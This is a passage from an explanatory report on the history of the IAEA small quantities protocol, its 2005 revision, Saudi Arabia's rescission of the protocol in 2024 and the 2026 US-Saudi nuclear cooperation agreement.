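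These totals are upper bounds, and most of the states that took the protocol probably held far less than the limits. The plutonium would also be spread across a hundred places. To collect 8 kg, a buyer would need nearly all the plutonium from at least nine of these states. If the buyer were another state with a protocol, it would exceed its own limit with the second delivery and would have to notify the IAEA in advance.

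A dishonest buyer would not do so, and the IAEA would then depend on the sellers. Under the protocol, each seller only had to mention the export in its annual report, so all nine deliveries could arrive before the IAEA received the first report. Under full agreements, each seller would have had to report its export within 30 days of the end of the month, which would have given the IAEA a chance to notice the pattern. The IAEA would still have had no advance warning, because the threshold for advance notice applies to each pair of countries separately and none of the nine sellers would reach it.

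### Who took the protocol

At least 39 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with a small quantities protocol by the end of 1990. This count comes from the dates in the IAEA's *Safeguards Current Status* (2007), assuming each protocol entered into force with its agreement, as Annex B provides. The count is a minimum because the list leaves out protocols that had lapsed before 2007. The NPT had 141 parties at the start of 1990 (Muller, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1990), so more than a quarter of them had the protocol.

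Eleven of the 39 had agreements in force before the IAEA issued the standard text, starting with New Zealand in February 1972. Twelve of the 39 were in Latin America and the Caribbean, nine in Asia and the Middle East, eight in Africa, six in the Pacific and four in Europe. Many were very small, such as Nauru, Kiribati, the Maldives and the Holy See. But large states such as Ethiopia and Sudan also had the protocol, as did some fairly rich ones, including Iceland and Singapore. Eligibility depended on how much nuclear material a state had, regardless of its population or wealth.

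The Netherlands and the United States are also on the list, but only for their territories in the area covered by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. The US agreement with the IAEA for its territories there is dated 17 February 1989. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore have a small quantities protocol that covered only a few islands.

Most of the growth in the number of protocols came after 1990. By June 2005 the Board had approved them for 90 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005). Mayhew and Pirnavskaia note in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that many states with protocols are developing countries that may have no nuclear laws or regulator. To write even a short initial report, such a state might have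 to find out for the first time which hospitals, universities and companies had nuclear material.

### Why the IAEA could not check who qualified

The IAEA would normally find out whether a state had less than 1 kg of plutonium by reading the state's initial report and sending inspectors to verify it. The protocol suspended both steps for any state below that limit, so the IAEA had to accept that a state qualified before it could check.

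The procedure relied on the state's own declaration. By 2002, the IAEA's booklet for governments included a sentence for states to put in their letter, stating that their nuclear material was below the limits and that none of it was in a facility. The Board then generally approved the protocol together with the agreement. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia write that the IAEA in effect concluded a protocol whenever it had no information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

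The same problem lasted as long as the protocol applied. Under Annex B, a protocol stops applying as soon as a state exceeds a limit or puts material in a facility, without any decision by the Board. If a state secretly fuelled a reactor, the IAEA would regain all its inspection rights that day but would not know it. If the IAEA became suspicious and asked to visit, the state could reply that it still qualified and that inspectors had no right to come. The IAEA's 2007 list marks protocols whose conditions still held "as far as the Secretariat is aware".

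Part I still gave the IAEA some ways to respond. It could ask the state for consultations, and a dispute could go to arbitration. The Board could call on the state to take urgent action, or find that the IAEA could not verify that nothing had been diverted. But the Board acts on a report from the Director General, who would have needed information from a source other than the state or the inspectors.

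One such source was the state's suppliers. If a country with a full agreement sold the 9 tonnes of natural uranium in the reactor example, it would have to report the export and name the recipient. The IAEA could compare that report with the buyer's annual report. The IAEA had no similar check on material that a state had made itself or had acquired before the agreements existed.

By the standards of 1974, the IAEA gave up less than this suggests, because inspectors in other states also worked mostly from what those states had declared. A government willing to lie in its letter about eligibility could also have lied in an initial report, and inspectors might not have caught it. But in the letter, a state declared only that its amounts were small. An initial report would have committed it to specific amounts, which the IAEA could have compared with suppliers' figures, and to specific places,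 which inspectors could have visited.

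## 1991 to 2005: why the exemption came to be seen as a weakness, and how it was revised

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme even though it had no small quantities protocol (SQP) and its comprehensive safeguards agreement applied in full. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after the UN Security Council, in a resolution of 3 April 1991, asked the agency's Director General to take charge of verifying its dismantlement. The discovery changed what the IAEA was expected to find out about every state, and it could find out least about states with an SQP.

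### From checking accounts to looking for what is missing

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked whether the material a state had declared was still there. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, quotes an internal note on the earlier approach. According to the note, the prevailing view had been that a state's nuclear work before its agreement entered into force was not relevant to the IAEA. After Iraq, the Board endorsed the IAEA's right and obligation to verify also that a state had no undeclared material or activities. In a report to the Board, the IAEA (2013) called the two tasks verifying "correctness" and "completeness". A declaration is correct if the declared material is what and where the state claims, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

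An SQP barely hinders the IAEA in checking that a state's declaration is correct, since a state with five grams of plutonium has hardly anything to check. But to check that the declaration is complete, the IAEA must be able to compare it with other evidence and carry out inspections, and the original protocol suspended both the initial report and the inspections.

The Board's first reforms did not reach SQP states. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections and asked for design information earlier, as soon as a state decides to build a facility. But a state with an original protocol did not have to accept special inspections, and it did not have to give notice of a facility until six months before nuclear material entered it. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, mention another early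 idea, that the IAEA should verify certain imports. This might have helped with countries that buy all their nuclear material abroad, but it was dropped during the review. The review kept a voluntary scheme under which states could report their trade in nuclear material and specified equipment from 1993, so the IAEA could sometimes learn from a supplier what an SQP state had bought.

North Korea's case soon showed why an initial report is useful. The country concluded its safeguards agreement in 1992 and declared its nuclear material. Inspectors then took environmental samples, which pick up traces of nuclear material, from equipment at the declared facilities. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more recently than it had declared, and in much larger quantities.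 The IAEA could find this contradiction because it had both North Korea's declaration and its own samples, neither of which it would have had in a state with an original protocol.

The SQP limits are well short of a bomb's worth of material, except those for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Quantities below these limits matter mostly for research. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* argues that Iraq had shown such quantities to be useful in weapons-related work. According to the internal note that Goldschmidt quotes, states had used exempted material to develop uranium conversion, enrichment, plutonium separation and fuel fabrication for undeclared activities, often in undeclared facilities.

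That evidence concerns material exempted at a state's request, which the IAEA knew about before it stopped tracking it. But exemptions and SQPs have the same quantity limits, so the evidence still indicates what a state can do with that much material. Under an original protocol, the IAEA might not even have known the material existed.

The discovery in 2004 of secret supply networks, including the one run by the Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan, gave another reason to worry about countries with no nuclear industry, because such networks could ship goods through their ports. IAEA and US State Department officials told GAO that SQPs made it harder to detect nuclear material and equipment passing through a country.

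According to Mayhew, IAEA staff discussed the weakness informally during Programme 93+2, the project begun in December 1993 that led to the Additional Protocol, but did not raise it formally with the Board until the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2003. In the meantime, the Board kept approving protocols in their original form. Mayhew does not explain the delay, but a separate fix for small states may have seemed less urgent because the Additional Protocol was meant to deal with undeclared activities everywhere.

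### What the Additional Protocol could not repair

Diamond reported in *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* (1997) that the Additional Protocol was the first major expansion of the IAEA's inspection powers in 25 years. But each state had to adopt it separately. The Acronym Institute noted that without it, the IAEA's legal authority stayed roughly where it had been before 1991. The IAEA had even less authority in states with an original SQP, because they were exempt from the initial report and routine inspections that the old system had included.

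Most SQP states had not brought an Additional Protocol into force by the time the Board took up the matter. As of June 2005, 20 of the 75 had done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*. In the other 55, the IAEA had very little ability to verify anything on the ground and had to judge compliance mainly from outside information. The IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System* reports that 42 SQP states had at least signed an Additional Protocol by September.

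Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board in 2005 that the IAEA still lacked some basic powers, even in a state with both instruments. It could not require or verify an initial report, insist on early design information or check the status of a facility. GAO added that the IAEA had no right to inspect certain nuclear facilities or install surveillance equipment in these countries.

The Additional Protocol supplements a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and its drafters could normally assume that the IAEA already had an inventory of the state's nuclear material. For a state with an original SQP, the IAEA had no such inventory. Under an Additional Protocol, it could ask about research on uranium enrichment but could not require a list of the uranium in the country. An Additional Protocol therefore reduced the problem, but obtaining an inventory required changing the SQP itself.

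### Two options in May 2005

An IAEA report from 2003, probably the Safeguards Implementation Report for that year, warned that the IAEA "has only very limited means" of verifying that a state with an SQP had no undeclared nuclear activities and was still below the limits. In February 2005 ElBaradei told the Board that the protocol was "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system", and his staff began consulting governments. On 13 May he submitted a report, GOV/2005/33, with two possible solutions.

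According to the Arms Control Association, ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had no credible information that any SQP state was engaged in nuclear weapons activities. He argued that the IAEA needed the right to apply appropriate verification measures in every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, whether or not it suspected that state of anything.

He preferred to abolish SQPs altogether, with the Board approving no more of them and calling on states that had one to rescind it. These states would then have the same duties as any other state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including submitting regular accounting reports and accepting routine inspections.

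The alternative was to modify the standard text. A state with little nuclear material could still have an SQP, but it would have to send an initial report, provide early design information and allow some inspections. A state with a planned or existing facility would no longer qualify. The requirements for regular accounting reports and routine inspections would stay suspended. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that this was deliberate, because a modified protocol was not supposed to be "tantamount to rescinding" the existing one.

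Abolishing SQPs would have added to the IAEA's workload, though probably not by much. According to GAO, the agency had 923 facilities and other locations under safeguards and about 250 inspectors at the end of 2004. If abolition had added one location in each of the 76 states with an SQP in force, the number of locations would have grown by about 8%. Each new location would have needed at most one routine inspection a year.

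Still, it was a bad time for the IAEA to take on more work. Its safeguards budget had just received its first real increase in 20 years, about $19 million spread over four years, and 38 of its 75 senior safeguards inspectors and high-level managers were due to retire within five years.

The objection about burden was stronger for the states. Mayhew reports that many governments had not set up a national accounting system, and that some doubted they could manage even the duties in the modified text. An initial report is prepared only once, but abolition would also have required governments to keep reporting on their inventories year after year.

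Governments also discussed whether to fix a structural weakness right away or wait until a particular country became a problem. Waiting would have spared dozens of states some paperwork for a danger that nobody had yet observed. But an SQP is an agreement between the IAEA and a state, so the IAEA can't change it without the state's consent. A government under suspicion would have the least reason to consent, and it could complain that the new rule was aimed at it. The June Board meeting came close to such a case. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* reported that Saudi Arabia was seeking an original protocol despite pressure from the United States, the European Union and Australia.

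### From the June discussion to the September decision

At the June meeting, the Board agreed that the SQP in its existing form was a weakness of the safeguards system and that it had to make a timely decision about what to do. It asked for more information on what each option would mean in practice, and did not choose between them at that meeting.

The Board's vice-chairperson, Jacek Bylica, conducted many of the consultations that followed. In early September, IAEA staff held a seminar, open to all parties to safeguards agreements, on the technical, legal and financial questions. Mayhew credits the seminar with calming worries about the IAEA's budget and the work states would have to do.

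On 20 September 2005 the Board chose modification. As the IAEA recorded, the Board:

- kept SQPs as part of the safeguards system, with a revised standard text and stricter conditions for having one;
- decided to approve only SQPs on the revised text from then on;
- authorised the Director General to exchange letters with every state that had an SQP, to bring the changes into effect;
- called on these states to complete the exchange as soon as possible; and
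- asked IAEA staff to help them set up and maintain national accounting systems.

ElBaradei did not get his preferred option, but he called the decision "timely and necessary". Ten days later the IAEA's General Conference, where all member states are represented, adopted a resolution encouraging SQP states to accept the changes "as soon as possible". The resolution added political support but did not amend any state's protocol.

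The IAEA's published accounts and those of Mayhew and the Arms Control Association do not name any Board members who opposed abolition. Mayhew says the decision was uncontroversial because ElBaradei had presented a well-explained problem with concrete solutions, and because there had been extensive consultation. This explains why the Board could act quickly, but not why it passed over abolition, the option ElBaradei preferred, since he had explained both options and governments had discussed both.

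Worries about cost are the best available explanation for why the Board revised the protocol instead of abolishing it, since they weighed more heavily against abolition. The political climate probably mattered too. At the same June meeting, the Board set up an advisory committee on safeguards, known as Committee 25. According to Mayhew, any proposal there that seemed to put more obligations on developing countries met immediate resistance, and the committee finished in 2007 without agreeing on any recommendations. Many SQP states were developing countries, and abolition would have given them the most new obligations.

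The form of the decision also made it easier to accept. No existing SQP would change until the state exchanged letters, so a government with doubts could let the decision pass and deal with its own protocol later. For the same reason, agreement among the Board's 35 members was weak evidence that the SQP states agreed, and many of them took years to accept the revision.

Abolition still had some support. On 7 October, GAO published a recommendation that the US State Department work with the IAEA to consider eliminating these protocols or at least reducing their number.

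### The two texts compared

The IAEA published the revised text in February 2006 as GOV/INF/276/Mod.1. Under this text, thirty articles in Part II of the safeguards agreement stay in force, up from five.

| Subject | Original protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A state below the paragraph 37 limits, with no nuclear material in a facility | A state below the same limits that has not decided to build a facility or authorised one |
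| Initial report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required, and the IAEA can verify it |
| Annual report on imports and exports | Required | Required, with no change |
| Regular reports on inventory changes and stocktaking | Suspended | Suspended |
| Description of places outside facilities that have nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Special report if material is lost | Suspended | Required |
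| Early design information | Notice six months before nuclear material enters a facility | Notice as soon as the state decides to build, after which the full rules on design information apply |
| Ad hoc and special inspections | Suspended | Allowed |
| Routine inspections | Suspended | Suspended |
| When the protocol lapses | The state exceeds a limit or puts nuclear material in a facility | The state exceeds a limit or decides to build or authorise a facility |

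The inspections are the most important change. Under the revised protocol, the IAEA can compare the initial report with what is actually in the state and can seek a special inspection if something seems wrong. The IAEA still relies on the state's own word at first, because the initial report is due only after the agreement and protocol enter into force, but it no longer has to accept that word as final.

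The original protocol left in force Article 41, the general duty to provide design information. The revised protocol suspends that duty, but a state with a revised protocol isn't supposed to have a facility to describe. Once the state decides to build one, its protocol lapses and Article 41 applies again, along with the rest of Part II.

In the earlier example, the state with 9 tonnes of natural uranium decides in 1980 to build a research reactor and loads the fuel in July 1985. Under the original protocol, the IAEA might not have learned of the uranium or the reactor until January 1985. Under the revised text, it would have learned of the uranium from the initial report in 1975 and of the reactor in 1980. It would have had over four more years to study the design, and could have asked for changes to the layout before construction began.

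It is harder to tell when a government has decided to build a nuclear facility than when fuel has entered a reactor. A cabinet might approve a feasibility study, choose a site and negotiate with suppliers for years before it formally authorises construction. The revised text does not specify which of these steps counts as the decision. A government that wants more time could argue that it has not yet decided, although the IAEA would now have a list of the state's nuclear material and some right to inspect during the dispute.

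A revised SQP gives early notice a firmer legal basis than some other agreements do, because the state promises in the protocol itself to notify the IAEA of its decision to build a facility. For states with significant nuclear activities, the duty to provide design information when they decide to build is in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran unilaterally withdrew from that part of its arrangements in March 2007, as Goldschmidt recounts. Once a revised SQP has lapsed, however, the deadlines for further design information depend on Subsidiary Arrangements that the state has yet to conclude.

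The new wording also has a small gap. A laboratory becomes a facility if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram, which can happen without any construction. Under the original text, the SQP would then lapse. Read literally, the revised text lets the state keep its protocol as long as it stays below the limit for each type of material. The IAEA summarises the new condition as excluding any state with a planned or existing facility, so the gap is probably unintentional.

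### Two references that disappeared after the Board's decision

The draft that the Board approved would have kept two more articles in force. After the decision, IAEA staff reviewed the text in light of comments from several member states and deleted the references to paragraphs 58 and 69.

These are general clauses at the start of the rules on reports and inspections. Article 58, in the protocol's numbering, obliges the state to provide the reports that the following articles describe, including regular accounting reports. Article 69 gives the IAEA the right to make the inspections that the following articles describe, including routine inspections. With the general clauses in force and the specific ones suspended, someone could have argued that the state owed all of the reports and had to admit all of the inspections.

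An IAEA official gave Arms Control Today much the same reason. The official said the IAEA wanted to avoid the impression that it was adding unintended obligations, and that keeping the two requirements "would not have added anything substantial". That seems right, because the articles on the initial report, ad hoc inspections and special inspections are all in force and each contains its own duty or right, so the IAEA lost no power by deleting the general clauses. But member states had evidently read the list closely. They had accepted modifying the protocol, and some did not want the drafting to bring back part of what abolishing it would have required.

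### What the revision still leaves suspended

A state with a revised protocol does not have to report changes in its inventory or the results of stocktaking. The detailed rules on measurement and record-keeping stay suspended, and so does the article on what a national accounting system should contain. The IAEA cannot carry out routine inspections. The state must give advance notice of imports above one effective kilogram but not of exports. Neither rule matters much below the SQP limits, because an import that large would usually put the state over a limit, and an export that large would usually require more material than it was allowed to hold.

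Losing routine inspections matters little at these quantities. The IAEA can use an ad hoc inspection to verify the initial report or any later change. For a physics department with one neutron source, an inspector can learn as much on an ad hoc visit as on a routine one.

The missing reports matter more, because without them the IAEA's information goes out of date. Suppose a state declares 9 tonnes of natural uranium in its initial report, and a few years later its scientists convert some of the uranium into metal. The state has imported and exported nothing, so the conversion doesn't appear in its annual report. Under full procedures, the IAEA would have received regular accounts that it could check for the change. Under the revised protocol, the IAEA might find out from an inspection, or from the state's declaration under an Additional Protocol if the state has one. Otherwise, the IAEA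 could go on relying on an outdated description.

The rules on exemptions could further reduce the information the IAEA has. The revised protocol puts these rules back in force, and their limits on nuclear material are the same as the protocol's own, so a state could list everything it has in the initial report and then ask the IAEA to exempt all of it. The IAEA would know what the state once had, which is more than it knew under the original protocol, but it would stop tracking the material. States have used exempted material for undeclared work in the past, so this is a weakness when a country has an active nuclear laboratory.

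Iraq gives reason to doubt that abolishing SQPs would have solved the larger problem of undeclared activity, since routine inspections and regular accounts had not exposed its programme. Full procedures keep good track of the material a state has declared. To look for undeclared material and activity, the IAEA relies more on the wider declarations and access in the Additional Protocol, which SQP states could refuse whether SQPs were abolished or revised.

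Whether to abolish or modify the protocol therefore mattered less than ElBaradei's preference for abolition might suggest. The revision gave the IAEA an initial inventory, the right to verify it, and early notice of new facilities. An IAEA official told Arms Control Today that this removed the "key limitations" of the old text. Full procedures would have added further benefit mainly in countries that held material close to the limits and were using it. The Board could have dealt with those countries by lowering the limits, particularly the 10 tonnes allowed for natural uranium, but it left the limits as they were in 1974.

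A much larger difference remained between states with the revised protocol and states with the original one. The Board could stop approving the old text, but if a country did not answer the Director General's letter, the IAEA still had no initial report from it and no right to inspect there.

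## 2005 to 2026: Saudi Arabia's insistence on equal treatment, and its later change of course

The Board approved a small quantities protocol (SQP) for Saudi Arabia in June 2005, three months before it stopped approving SQPs based on the 1974 text. The United States, the European Union and Australia had pressed Saudi Arabia either to do without the protocol or to let inspectors in anyway. It replied that it would do more only if the other states with SQPs did the same.

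### The request of spring 2005

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988, but in 2005 it still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, long after the treaty's deadline. About 30 other parties also lacked one, according to PBS News Hour's *Pending IAEA-Saudi Agreement May Undermine NPT Goals* (2005). That spring, Saudi Arabia asked the IAEA for an agreement and an SQP together.

The request was awkward for the IAEA's staff. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, they had recommended in February that the Board approve no new SQPs. But a later report in Dawn cited sources close to the agency as saying that it was urging Board members to accept the Saudi request, because it wanted the kingdom to meet its treaty obligation. The IAEA had no binding undertaking from Saudi Arabia and no yearly reports on its trade in nuclear material, and an agreement would provide both, even with most of its procedures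 suspended.

American diplomats first tried to persuade Saudi Arabia to withdraw its request or put it on hold. By early June they were looking for a compromise. Mark Goodman of the State Department told PBS News Hour that Saudi Arabia could promise to allow inspections, pledge to adopt the revised protocol once it existed, or wait for the stricter rules before signing. The first option looked possible for a while, because an EU diplomat had said the Saudis were ready to state publicly that they would accept inspections beyond what the protocol required.

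The Dutch delivered the EU's own formal approach in Riyadh on 12 June, because Luxembourg, which held the EU presidency, had no embassy there. Saudi Arabia now said it would make a gesture only "if other signatories to the SQP made such gestures also", according to an EU diplomat quoted in Dawn. The New York Sun's *Nuclear Watchdog Exempts Saudis From Inspection* cited a stricter version from a confidential EU briefing, in which the deputy foreign minister, Prince Turki bin Mohammed, offered additional information "only if all other parties" to the protocol did the same.

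The Board approved the agreement and the protocol on 16 June, and Saudi Arabia and the IAEA signed them that day (IAEA, *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009).

### What the rules allowed each side to ask

Saudi Arabia had a good claim to a small quantities protocol. Under the 1974 text, eligibility depended on two conditions about a state's nuclear material, not on its wealth, neighbours or ambitions. IAEA officials said they had no reason to doubt that Saudi Arabia met both conditions. Seventy-five other states already had the protocol in force, and developing and non-aligned countries supported Saudi Arabia's right to the same terms.

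It is less clear whether Saudi Arabia was entitled to the protocol. Neither the NPT nor INFCIRC/153 gives states a right to an SQP, and each one needed the Board's approval. Diplomats called approval automatic for any state that qualified, but they were describing the Board's usual practice. An expert told PBS News Hour that the IAEA was "duty bound" to submit the request, but that only required putting it on the Board's agenda, and the Board could still refuse it.

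Refusing would still have been difficult. Diplomats told Reuters that the Board could hardly turn Saudi Arabia down without first changing its policy on SQPs, which they expected to take months or years. The change took three months, so the Board could have held the request until September and offered Saudi Arabia the revised text. In hindsight, the delay would have done no harm, because the agreement did not enter into force until 2009. But in June 2005 nobody could be sure that the Board would decide in September, and delaying one applicant would have looked like the discrimination Saudi Arabia was complaining about.

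The governments asking Saudi Arabia for more access were also within the rules, because an SQP limits what the IAEA can demand, but a state can always offer more. One non-aligned diplomat who accepted Saudi Arabia's right to the protocol saw no reason for it to refuse further access, unless it felt that agreeing would damage its prestige.

Their reasons were harder to defend as grounds for giving Saudi Arabia different terms. The press had linked the kingdom to Iraq's pre-war nuclear programme and to Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, but there was no evidence of a Saudi weapons programme. A European diplomat said the worry was less about the kingdom's nuclear programme than about its importance in a region where the IAEA was investigating Iran. INFCIRC/153 does not let the IAEA set inspection effort on that basis, and a state could reasonably object to stricter terms because of its neighbour's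 conduct. Critics also pointed to the timing. *Saudi Nuclear Intentions and the IAEA Small Quantities Protocol*, by the American watchdog group POGO, called the request opportunistic because the IAEA was already questioning the protocol.

The 1974 text suspended special inspections, so the IAEA could only trust Saudi Arabia or persuade it to volunteer. The September 2005 revision provided an option between these two for every SQP state that accepted it, without singling any out.

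It also tested Saudi Arabia's argument. In June, the kingdom could say that other governments were asking it to do alone what 75 other states did not have to do. From September, all of them were supposed to accept a common standard. If Saudi Arabia objected only to being singled out, it could have adopted the revised text along with the others. But if it meant Prince Turki's version literally, it could refuse as long as any one other state did. Equal treatment could also have meant lighter safeguards for no one. According to *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ElBaradei had wanted to abolish SQPs so that the IAEA could treat all states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement alike.

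### A new reactor under the old text

The agreement and protocol entered into force on 13 January 2009, more than three years after the Board stopped approving the 1974 text. The Board's decision applied to new approvals, so the Saudi protocol, which it had already approved, took effect with the original wording.

(Some accounts of the case get the dates wrong. In its answers to questions about the US-Saudi deal, the Arms Control Association (2026) writes that Saudi Arabia negotiated a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024. It had had one since 2009, and what ended in 2024 was the protocol.)

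Keeping the old text began to matter when an Argentine company started building a research reactor near Riyadh. The decision to build would have ended the protocol under the revised text, but the 1974 text kept it in force while the reactor had no fuel, and the IAEA had no right to visit the site. Saudi Arabia also approved a national programme in 2017 that included large power reactors, and in 2022 it invited technical bids for two of them.

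In March 2024, Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University in Riyadh, noted that the IAEA was still monitoring Saudi Arabia under the original 1974 text because the country had so little nuclear material or activity. He also described significant developments in its nuclear energy plans. The 1974 text allowed a state to develop such plans while remaining under its terms.

### The decision to give up the protocol

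Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General since 2019, called on the dozens of states with SQPs to amend or rescind them, and his agency held talks with Saudi Arabia for years. Saudi Arabia could no longer move to the middle tier, the revised protocol that most of its neighbours had accepted, because a state with a planned or existing facility doesn't qualify. It could either rescind its protocol or keep the old one until fuel reached the reactor, which would end the protocol automatically. While the protocol was still in force, Grossi told reporters that a stronger system would obviously be needed once nuclear material arrived, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA in wide-ranging talks with Saudi Arabia on tougher nuclear checks*.

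On 25 September 2023 Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told the IAEA's General Conference that the kingdom had decided to rescind the SQP. He gave no date, and for months there was little sign of progress. Saudi Arabia submitted its formal request in July 2024. That September the minister told the next General Conference that it was working with the IAEA on the necessary subsidiary agreements and aimed to finish by the end of December, as USAGM's *Saudi Arabia plans to allow tougher nuclear oversight by IAEA this year* (2024) reported. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024) records that an exchange of letters rescinding the protocol entered into force on 31 December 2024.

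UNIDIR attributes Saudi Arabia's change of course to its plan to get more of its energy from nuclear power. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* treated the 2023 announcement as a concession in talks on normalising relations with Israel, in which Saudi Arabia wanted American nuclear technology in return. The two explanations are compatible, because a country that wants foreign reactors needs suppliers who trust its safeguards. Saudi Arabia also gave up little by acting early, since loading fuel into its research reactor would have ended the protocol anyway.

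Saudi Arabia accepted full procedures when its own plans required them, and the conduct of other exempt states explains less of its change of course. Eleven states still had the original text when the IAEA drew its conclusions for 2025, so Prince Turki's strict condition was never met.

The United Arab Emirates, another Gulf state with nuclear power plans, had taken the same step in 2019. According to UNIDIR, it and Saudi Arabia are the only Middle Eastern states to have rescinded an SQP. Eleven others in the region still had one in May 2025, and all but Yemen's used the revised text.

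### What rescission changed and what it left out

Since 31 December 2024, all of Part II has applied in Saudi Arabia. Grossi said this increased the IAEA's ability to verify the peaceful use of nuclear material there. The change did not give the IAEA the access that an Additional Protocol would, and neither Grossi nor Prince Abdulaziz mentioned that protocol in September 2024.

| Subject | Original SQP, 2009 to 2024 | Full agreement, since 31 December 2024 | What an Additional Protocol would add |
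|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material in the country | Yearly report on imports and exports | Initial report, then regular reports on changes and stocktaking | Wider information on the nuclear programme as a whole |
| Research reactor without fuel | Notice six months before nuclear material goes in | Design information that the IAEA can check on site | Short-notice access to all buildings on the site |
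| Inspections | None | Ad hoc, routine and special | Complementary access to follow up questions about undeclared activity |
| Uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research without nuclear material | No regular access | No regular access; a special inspection may be possible after consultation | Declarations and access |

The immediate gain is mostly in information. If the reactor holds little fuel, the agreement allows only one routine inspection of it a year.

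Rescinding the SQP probably did not settle what the IAEA can learn about a uranium mill in Saudi Arabia. In 2020 the press reported claims by Western officials that Saudi Arabia had built a plant with Chinese help to process uranium ore. The Saudi government denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) states that the comprehensive safeguards agreement would require the government to declare such a plant. But Article 32 of the agreement excludes material in mining or ore processing, and ore mills are not in the list of plants that count as facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) instead lists mining and milling among the activities that need an Additional Protocol, which seems right.

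### The US-Saudi agreement of 2026

For years the United States would not conclude a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted an Additional Protocol and gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The Trump administration dropped these conditions. The two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and it went to Congress on 24 August. The agreement leaves open the possibility of enrichment in Saudi Arabia, up to 20% according to the Arms Control Association.

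In place of the Additional Protocol there is a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. Saudi Arabia would have to give the agency:

- a list of the sites where it cooperates with the United States, with a description of the buildings used for this work;
- details of the nuclear material and technology it imports from the United States;
- a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities; and
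- access to the covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there.

Any enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the deal would have to take place at a covered site, where the terms resemble parts of an Additional Protocol. The terms do not cover mines, laboratories or workshops that have no connection with the United States, or give inspectors complementary access to undeclared places. The IAEA could still request a special inspection of such places because Saudi Arabia rescinded its Small Quantities Protocol in 2024, but it would have to consult Saudi Arabia first.

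Whether people consider this enough depends partly on which sites they have in mind. Grossi has said that the inspection provisions are satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The Arms Control Association considers them inadequate because the inspections cannot show that there is no undeclared activity elsewhere in the country. That objection is well supported, because without an Additional Protocol the IAEA can normally draw only the weaker safeguards conclusion, about declared material, however closely it monitors the covered sites.

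The deal also fits poorly with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate their nuclear exports. Since 2011 these non-binding guidelines have made an Additional Protocol a condition for supplying enrichment technology, though "pending this" a supplier may accept other appropriate agreements with the IAEA. The US administration could say that its bilateral agreement qualifies, but "pending this" implies that an Additional Protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has not promised one. *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the United States led the push for the 2011 rule.

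Saudi Arabia's public position has changed since 2005. At an NPT meeting in spring 2025, its representative Sarah Al-Quba'a rejected "additional conditions outside the framework of the NPT", Saudi Gazette reported. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the kingdom is within its rights to decline it. In 2005, however, Saudi Arabia argued for parity, measuring its duties by what other states in its position did. By that measure it would now be under pressure to accept the Additional Protocol, which 144 states have ratified. It now appeals to what the treaty requires instead, though it has made an exception in the bilateral agreement by accepting extra inspection in exchange for American technology.

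The UAE also has a claim to equal treatment, and its claim is in writing. Its 2009 agreement with the United States lets Washington end cooperation if the UAE enriches uranium or reprocesses fuel. In an accompanying minute, the United States promises the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gives other countries in the Middle East. According to the Congressional Research Service, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its agreement to match any better terms. If the United States made a concession to Saudi Arabia on enrichment, the UAE could therefore ask for the same.

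In early December 2026 the US Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block the Saudi deal. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* described the resolution as unlikely to pass both houses, and President Trump could veto it if it did. If the deal is not blocked, it could take effect after 14 December, although Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first normalise relations with Israel. The IAEA's Board must also approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before any nuclear cooperation can begin.

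## 2005 to 2026: what the revision asks of a small state, and why acceptance was slow

After September 2005, the revised text applied to a government that already had a small quantities protocol (SQP) only if that government agreed to it. The Director General writes to propose the change, and if the government accepts in its reply, the two letters together amend the protocol. If the government never replies, the original protocol stays in force.

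The IAEA's General Conference cannot override this. In a September 2023 resolution, it asked every state with an unmodified protocol to amend or rescind it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). A year later, member states welcomed the Board's 2005 decision in another IAEA resolution, which was also a request.

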